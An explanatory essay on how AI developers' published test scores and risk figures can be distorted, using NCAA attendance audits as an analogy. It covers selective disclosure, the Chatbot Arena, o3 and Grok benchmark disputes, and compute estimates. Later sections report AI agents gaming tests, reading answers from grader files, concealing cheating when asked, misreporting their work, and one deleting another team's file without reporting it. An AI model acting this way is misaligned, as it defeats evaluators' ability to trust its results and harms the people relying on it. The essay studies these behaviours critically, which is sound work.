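The NCAA required an audit. Each school had to send the NCAA certified attendance figures by 15 February and keep the supporting records for four years. At Kent State University, which had received a warning after the 2009 season, the auditors worked for the university. The Kent Stater's *90Ksu reached with help of department money* reconstructed what happened in 2010 from records and interviews. In December, after the last game, the athletics department used $113,610 from a marketing contract to buy 22,722 tickets through the ticket office at $5 each. Staff then spread those tickets across the season's games, and the paid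 total for the season passed 90,000.

The athletic director, Joel Nielsen, insisted that the tickets had existed and gone out before the games. The ticket manager at the time said that Nielsen and a colleague had "bought" them in December. The audit could not settle the matter, because it compared money received with tickets recorded, which matched. But it also reported that fewer than 45,000 people had come, less than half the paid total.

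A school that missed the attendance requirement twice within ten years faced a ban from the end-of-season bowl games, and could lose its place in the division if it failed again. But outsiders could not check how the NCAA enforced the rule. The Ball State Daily News' *An empty rule* (2011) found that the association would not release the audited figures or say which schools had fallen short. It had never removed a school from the division. Some years later, MattSBN's *The NCAA's attendance requirement* counted 14 programmes below 15,000 in the NCAA's published figures and nearly 30 in Bachman's scan data, all of which kept their places in the division.

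The NCAA abolished the attendance requirement on 4 October 2023, with immediate effect, calling it "ineffective". It instead raised the minimum that top-division schools must spend on athletes' scholarships from $4 million to $6 million a year, and gave current members until August 2027 to comply. Scholarship spending is a poor measure of a team's popularity, but the money has to go towards aid for real athletes, whereas a ticket could count as paid attendance even if nobody used it. Attendance was a poor choice for a threshold because the school supplied the number, could easily raise it and stood to lose its status if it was too low. A threshold that rewards an AI developer for a low risk score creates a similar temptation to report a lower number.

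### The logs behind an AI score

Bachman's records largely settled how many tickets were scanned at the gates. The schools' replies were about what else an attendance figure should include and how many people the scanners had missed.

AI developers hold a similar record of their own tests. A developer needs a grade for each task to calculate a benchmark score, and its evaluation logs normally also contain the model's answers and steps. OpenAI could not have reported 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks without a verdict on each task. Such logs could settle many arguments about published scores. For example, with the result of every task in Agents' Last Exam, anyone could calculate Claude Fable 5.2's score with and without the nine tasks that used a fallback model, and see whether including them changed the ranking.

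Outsiders seldom see these logs. Public-records laws cover state universities but not the internal files of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can decline a request as the Dodgers did. Developers also have better reasons for secrecy than stadium operators do. Published test questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, and logs of hacking tests may contain working attacks. Developers could still publish a list of task numbers and grades, or let an outside reviewer read the full logs in confidence.

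A reviewer would still have to ask for the right records. In a request to the University of Connecticut, published as UConn's *FOI #26-230* (2026), Covucci named ticket scans, phone codes and radio-tag entry logs so that the university could not answer with ticket sales. A reviewer requesting an AI test's logs would have to ask for every run on the released model, including failed and discarded ones, because the developer could answer a request for "the results" with only the run it had chosen to publish.

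Kent State's added tickets show why the reviewer also needs to know when each entry was made. The auditors there at least had a second record that the purchase did not change, the count of people who came. A developer's records of computing use might serve the same purpose, since a test run missing from the log would still have used computer time. A reviewer could also copy the log as soon as a test finishes, before the company decides which results to publish.

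## How do incentives distort what developers report?

An AI developer gains from some test results and loses from others, and usually decides which to publish. High capability scores bring in customers and investors. High scores on tests of dangerous skills can force the developer to pay for safeguards or delay a release, and any bad result gives the developer a reason to withhold it. A reader who knows only that the developer has a stake in the results can't tell whether a given figure is likely to be too high or too low, or whether the developer has left out a worse one.

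### The three pressures

A developer can raise a capability score without lying. It can choose the most favourable harness, report the highest effort setting and fill its table with benchmarks on which its model leads. Rivals then have to do the same or look worse than they are, even if they would prefer a stricter comparison.

Tests of dangerous skills create the opposite pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, rules out deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations. As with college football's 15,000 rule, the organisation that supplies the figure also faces the consequences if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

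A low score is also easier to produce than a high one. Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to draw out a system's strongest performance. A tester who gives the model too little time or poor tools will get a low score without falsifying anything. Retesting and reporting only the lowest score also makes a low result more likely. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model reaches 50% on a 200-question test, and the model's true success rate is 52%. The model has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50% on a single test. If the developer can run three tests with fresh questions and report the lowest score, the chance rises to about 60%.

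The third pressure is to leave information out. Staufer and colleagues argue that companies under evaluation, in AI as elsewhere, have strong incentives to game the process and influence the reporting. The 20 evaluation reports they graded scored lowest on disclosing how the testers were selected and paid, with an average of 0.15 out of 2.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe how cigarette companies kept quiet about their own research confirming that smoking was harmful and, from 1954, paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI developers. But AI developers are in a similar position, since they too know more than outsiders about the risks of a product they want to sell.

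### Does danger sell?

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that developers exaggerate danger because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for stricter regulation, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the company would be accused of using frightening scenarios as a "marketing ploy" and of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

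The first accusation has some basis, since a security firm might well buy GPT-6 Astra for the hacking skill behind its perfect ExploitBench score.

Amodei's proposals would make testing mandatory for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block or reverse a release that failed. A company that was inventing dangers would therefore be inviting the government to stop its own products. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that developers exaggerate dangers as marketing. It is a poor reply to the charge that they do so to secure their dominance, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that might put a small rival out of business.

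The same company can also both exaggerate and understate danger. A developer may profit from talking about danger in general and still prefer a score just below the threshold that would delay its next release. Outsiders can't determine its motives, but they can test a specific claim, such as a claim that a model writes working attacks on known security flaws.

### Why silence should not pay

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why hiding bad news might be pointless. Suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows the quality of its own model. The developer can publish the true figure or stay silent, but it can't lie.

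If buyers assume a silent developer is average, they value its model at 50 out of 100, so every developer that scores above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then realise that the silent developers all score between 0 and 50 and value their models at 25, which leads every developer above 25 to publish. Each round halves the cut-off, and after seven rounds it is below 1. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers treat silence as a score of zero.

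The argument depends on publishing doing little harm to the developer. If publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets, unravelling stops at 20. Developers below 20 have an average quality of 10, so a developer at exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not.

Developers' incentive to disclose also depends on whether buyers can trust what they publish. If nobody can check the figures, every developer can claim a quality of 100 out of 100. Buyers learn to ignore the claims, and a developer with a quality of 90 can't distinguish itself from one with 10. Verification exposes false claims and also puts developers that publish nothing at a disadvantage, because buyers can take silence as a sign of poor results.

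In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that the argument can also fail when readers don't know whether a company has any results to hide. Suppose 75 of 100 developers have run a test, and readers can't tell which ones. The 50 that scored above 33 publish their scores. The silent half consists of the 25 that never ran the test, whose average quality is 50, and the 25 that scored below 33, whose average is about 17. The silent group averages about 33, so a developer that scored 30 gains by staying silent, since readers can't distinguish it from those that have nothing to report.

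If readers put the probability that a developer ran the test at p, the cut-off in this example is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

Even when readers are 99% sure that the developer ran the test, it can safely hide any score below about 9.

Readers are in this position when a launch post omits a familiar benchmark, because the developer may have scored badly or never run the test. Chance determines whether Dye's companies have information, but AI developers have more freedom because they can skip tests they expect to go badly. Announcing tests before running them would remove some of the uncertainty, since readers would know which results to expect.

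### The best of ten

A developer can also make several versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best score. Suppose that it tests ten equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 50%, on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, which is 5.4 points. The bias grows slowly as the developer tests more versions:

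| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points |
| 27 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points |

As with effort settings, the bias is smaller when every version answers the same questions. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 5.4 points to 3.8.

Choosing the highest-scoring version can also find a better model. Suppose the ten versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the standard error of the test. The highest score will then be about 7.7 points above the average version's true rate. Half of that lead reflects a better model, and the other half is luck, which retesting the winner on new questions would remove.

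### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, centred on this kind of selection. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models developers were testing under false names. They traced 27 private versions to Meta and ten to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

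Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in the summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the detailed account. They also ran a real trial, in which two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

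The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. LMArena, defending its own product, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. It called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrived.

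The estimates differ because they imply different amounts of variation between versions. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance would produce with 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27, and 100 points from ten requires about 65. Chance alone can't produce spreads as large as the last two with so many votes, so the larger gains are possible only if voters like some versions much more than others.

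LMArena is therefore probably right that luck adds little to a rating once thousands of votes are in. The trial with identical copies is consistent with this, because each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between copies is ordinary. But early ratings are based on fewer votes. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest-rated one would start about 20 points too high.

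Even when versions really differ, one that pleases Arena voters may not be better at other work, and frequent testing gives a developer more of the voters' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena and ArenaHard scores, but that doesn't show that training for one would raise a model's score on the other by as much.

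Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score so readers could see which tests a developer had run. LMArena instead planned to mark a rating as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the label once the released model had received another 2,000 votes. The new votes would correct for a rating inflated by luck, but the discarded scores would remain hidden.

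### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta tested its 27 versions just before it released the Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch announcement advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version people could download.

Within days, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review. Llama 4 consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers in them, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena also put the downloadable version through the same voting, and it ranked 32nd.

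heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the free model. When The Verge asked about it, Meta said it experimented with all kinds of versions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company and was openly critical of Meta, so he was not a neutral source, but his account fits what LMArena had already found about the Arena rating.

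The rating of 1417 may have accurately measured the version that voters saw. But that version was different from the downloadable model, and repeating the vote with it would not have exposed the difference. The downloadable model was not a poor model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time of release.

### How much developers disclose

If unravelling worked well, developers would disclose most of what buyers and governments want to know. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is one attempt to measure how far they fall short. It scores companies on specific questions about their models. One question in the December 2025 edition asked for the five largest public datasets used in training. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta 0 for answering that Maverick had trained on about 22 trillion tokens (fragments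 of text or other data) from a mix of public data, licensed data and Meta's own products. The answer gave the total amount of data but did not name the datasets.

Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks, also leave out a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from leaving out practices that other AI companies have already adopted.

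Vague thresholds make it easier for developers to yield to the downward pressure. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A developer that has not set a threshold in advance can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions, without a record of changes that would let outsiders judge the reasons.

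These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may act more or less carefully than its written framework suggests. Poor disclosure also doesn't prove that a company is hiding bad news. Staufer and colleagues gave four Google DeepMind documents average grades ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, which suggests that habits and deadlines within one company also affect how much it reports.

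### Results that cost the developer money

Developers sometimes act on bad results and make them public. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

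The model that OpenAI shelved after safety tests was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

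OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its own tests, which is good evidence that developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about how they handle problems that customers would not notice. Users would probably have complained about an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, so releasing it had commercial risks too. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances would be easier to ignore. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI has kept the model private.

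OpenAI has also published figures that run against its interests. When it reported GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, it questioned that score and included a much lower result from a newer test.

The law also gives developers a reason not to invent results. In the United States, securities Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. A developer that made up a benchmark score to raise money could face lawsuits and a fraud investigation. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that never mentions a failed test is therefore less likely to violate that ban than one that tells investors the best of its ten scores is typical.

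## What have outsiders found when they measured AI systems themselves?

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it and compare their figure with the developer's. When the two differ, it is often because each side measured something different under the same name. For instance, voters on Chatbot Arena had rated a version of Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download. Outsiders can find a gap fairly easily, but explaining it tends to require information that only the developer has.

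### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve more than 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, far more than any other model at the time. The research group Epoch AI had built the benchmark. Its main part contains 300 mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days to solve, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

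*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI tested it and published the result on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, according to Dataconomy (2025).

The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's score of 10% is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI used 290 unpublished problems, so its score has a standard error of 1.8 points. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180, which would give its score a standard error of 3.2 points. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference.

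The change of problems can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 solved, and 25% on 180 means 45. Even if the larger set contained all 180 earlier problems, and all 29 that o3 solved for Epoch AI were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set.

That leaves computing power and the version of the model as possible explanations. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had said that o3 passed 25% with aggressive settings for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score close to Epoch AI's, so a careful reader could have expected something like 10% in ordinary use. According to ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its puzzles, the o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model. To separate the two causes, someone would have to test the December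 version with little computing power or the released version with a lot. Outsiders could not run the December version because OpenAI never sold it, and they did not know how much computing power to use for the released one.

FrontierMath was also not fully independent of OpenAI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for the 300 problems, and acknowledges that it had not been clear enough about this with contributors or the public. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch AI withheld a separate set from OpenAI.

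Epoch AI can test whether OpenAI honoured the verbal agreement by using the set of problems it kept back. A model that had learned the answers would do much better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on the others. The 10% score is also some evidence against training on the solutions, since a model that had memorised many of them would probably have scored higher. It is weaker evidence about the December version, which Epoch AI did not test.

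Both scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. Newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 when Crouse wrote about the gap, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems much harder than those in the benchmark.

### Grok 3 and the vote of 64

Two months after the o3 announcement, Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart in which two versions of its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) reports that OpenAI employees objected because the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under "cons@64", the method used for Grok's winning scores. Under cons@64, the model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. When only the first answer counted, both versions of Grok scored below o3-mini-high.

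Taking a model's most common answer over many attempts can raise its score a great deal. Suppose a model never solves a fifth of an exam's questions and answers each of the others correctly in 70% of its attempts, and its wrong answers vary. With one attempt per question, it will score 56% on average. With 64 attempts, the right answer will be the most common one on nearly all the questions it can solve, and its score will rise to about 80%. Both figures are accurate, but a customer who asks each question once will get 56% on average.

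Finding the problem required no new test, because the missing scores were already available. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those had compared OpenAI's models only with one another. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked how much computing each model had needed for its best score, which neither company's figures showed. Generating 64 answers takes roughly 64 times as much computing as generating one, a difference that does not appear in a chart of percentages.

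### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Developers long used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It has 500 tasks from real software projects. The model writes a fix for each one, and automated tests check whether it works.

Companies' scores on this benchmark were often less comparable than they looked. Since o3-mini, OpenAI had reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. A score of 80% on OpenAI's 477 tasks could mean anything from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. Anthropic also changed how many runs it averaged, from 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 25 for Opus 4.6 and back to 5 for Opus 4.7. Averaging fewer runs leaves more luck in a score but doesn't bias it up or down.

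An outsider could have fixed all that by running every model the same way, but the benchmark also had worse faults that a rerun would have reproduced. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These faults distort the score in opposite directions. A model that has memorized a published fix scores too high, while one that writes a different but correct fix can score too low. Together, the faults also put a ceiling on what a model should score without memorized fixes, which most test scores lack. If the tests for 10% of the tasks accepted only fixes with details that the task never mentioned, a model working from the task alone could hardly score above 90%, so a score of 95% would suggest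 memorization rather than skill.

Nobody outside the companies can correct the old scores, because developers don't publish their training data in enough detail to show which problems each model had seen. OpenAI deserves credit for auditing a benchmark on which its own models did well. But by then high scores had made the test less useful for telling the leading models apart, so OpenAI lost little by giving it up.

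### How often do agents cheat?

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. At the start of December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grading.

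Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. The closest figure from a developer is OpenAI's count of serious misconduct by the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was 34 flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or 0.063%. Gray Swan's rate is about 13 times as high.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
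| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two figures for Astra are compatible. They concern different versions of the model, and OpenAI counted only conduct that a user would strongly object to. OpenAI also took its tasks from its staff's past work, whereas Gray Swan wrote scenarios to measure cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If only one in 13 of OpenAI's tasks had offered a similar opportunity to cheat, a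 model that took such opportunities equally often in both tests would produce both rates.

Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeats each variant five times, and averages the cheating rates of the 25 scenarios. Faisal mistakenly describes this average as the share of scenarios in which a model cheated, since a single scenario would be 4% of the total and Astra's rate is 0.8%.

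These rates have large margins of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. In a sample of that size, Astra's 0.8% would be one cheated run. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, and the firm says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and is working with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, on 12 more benchmarks. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and OpenAI's models take the top four places. There is some evidence against favouritism. On a test of hidden malicious instructions, Google's newest models were among the strongest, while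 attackers succeeded against an Nvidia model in 94.3% of cases within 15 attempts.

The firm publishes its results for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. As a result, outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair or rerun the test to check figures such as Grok's 50.9%.

The published rates also don't show why Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google may have trained the newer models to cheat less, or those models may be better at recognising a test.

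Outsiders have found much more cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

Cheating of this kind can inflate a capability score. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, without checking how many of the passes involved cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of those runs ended in a solution without cheating. Some models searched the internet for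 published answers, and others read the answer from the testing system's files.

An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Dreadnode's 37.1% is higher partly because it is a share of passes rather than of all runs. As a share of all runs it is 15.4%, still about fifty times NIST's rate. Stern warnings cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the models cheated more when warned.

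These findings don't show how much of Claude Opus 4.6's score was earned without cheating. Dreadnode's models could search the web, and a test without web access would have closed off one of the main ways to cheat. An auditor with Anthropic's logs could find out by checking the passes one by one, as Dreadnode did.

### The election test

Outsiders' figures need checking too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has corrected one of its estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. In other cases the developer disputes how the outsider ran the test, as happened shortly before the American elections of November 2026.

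The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers build Claude into their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Voters mostly use the website or the app, so if Anthropic is right, the nonprofit may have measured something other than the product the public uses. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft instead said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

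Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A chatbot on a website can have instructions and search tools that the bare model lacks, and both affect answers about polling places and deadlines. But developers' own scores, like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, can also come from a setup the public doesn't use. A developer that rejects an outsider's figure on these grounds should apply the same standard to its own.

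Whether the nonprofit's reply settles the matter depends on how many questions it asked. If it had asked 100 by each route and found 33% of the answers wrong through the developer interface and 25% on the website, the standard error of the difference would be 6.4 points. The two results would be statistically compatible, but there could easily be a real improvement of eight points. With 1,000 questions by each route, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, and the same gap would be too large to put down to chance.

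The dispute is unusually easy to resolve, because anyone can use both versions of Claude. A second group could ask both the same questions on the same day and publish the answers side by side. It could not repeat the October test exactly, because companies change their chatbots and election information goes out of date.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders cannot see some of the most important figures through a public interface. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments use it to decide which models to regulate, and outsiders use it to judge how fast AI is advancing. Developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons.

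Outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model. For the usual kind of language model,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at a time, and D is the number of tokens of training text. If the developer publishes neither N nor D, an estimator has to infer them from clues such as the price of using the model.

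They can also start from the hardware:

C = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of capacity, 25,000 of these chips would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 7 × 10²⁵ in twelve weeks.

Data centres are hard to hide, which makes the number of chips easier to estimate than the size of a model. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and power supply limits how many chips a site can run. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate could be off by a good deal and still show that the American site is far larger.

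Outsiders can learn little about any one model from the size of a site, because the site looks the same from outside however its owner uses the chips. A site with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of capacity would carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. The owner could use those for four training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ operations or 17 runs of 7.3 × 10²⁵, and could also use much of the capacity to serve customers.

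In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable anywhere, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same point publicly that day and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

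The effect on one outside estimate is visible in the replies to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, revised two guesses:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute from 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
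| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Together, the two changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. The calculation assumes more training text for larger models, so an error in the parameter count affects the result twice. Nesov's new estimate also can't serve as a check on Anthropic's statement, because Nesov adjusted it to fit that statement.

The statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, so public estimates for those two could still be right. A limit of 10²⁶ is also much less informative than a figure for each model.

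Anthropic has reasons to report low compute. It makes the company look efficient, and it could keep its models outside some rules on advanced AI that apply only above 10²⁶ operations. But McCandlish said that since June Anthropic had recommended lowering that threshold to 10²⁵, and expected the change to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. A company understating its compute to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, so the proposal makes the statement more believable, though it doesn't confirm it.

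A cloud company that rents chips to Anthropic would know how many it had supplied and for how long, which would set an upper limit on the figure, but it wouldn't necessarily know which model the chips were used to train. Rivals are in no better position to check than other outsiders. Checking the figure requires someone who can read the records of each training run and see which runs went into each released model, including any failed or preliminary runs that the company might prefer not to count.

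Evaluators are starting to get access of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures including how Anthropic divides its computing power. METR has already assessed how far AI is speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. The same arrangement would suit a claim about compute, since an evaluator could confirm that a model had stayed below 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number.

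### What a public interface can settle

Customers can establish how a model on sale behaves on a given day and at given settings. Epoch AI used this access to show that buyers of o3 would not get the advertised 25%, and anyone could use it to check whether Claude's election answers differ between the website and the developer interface. Customers can also show that a problem exists. One well-documented case of a model reading the answer from a test's files proves that this can happen, even if the developer is secretive.

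Showing that something is rare takes far more work. To confirm that a model misbehaves in no more than 0.063% of tasks, an outsider would need about 4,800 runs with no incidents. Measuring a rate that low to within about a third would take about as many tasks as OpenAI used, more than 50,000, and a reliable way to grade each one. A developer can run tests of that size on its own computers, but a nonprofit has to pay the customer's price for each run.

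Customers also see less of what the model does, because developers commonly hide its written reasoning from them or summarise it. Apollo Research could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, so it could count how often the model mentioned being tested. A tester who sees only the answers may record good behaviour without being able to tell whether the model had recognised the test.

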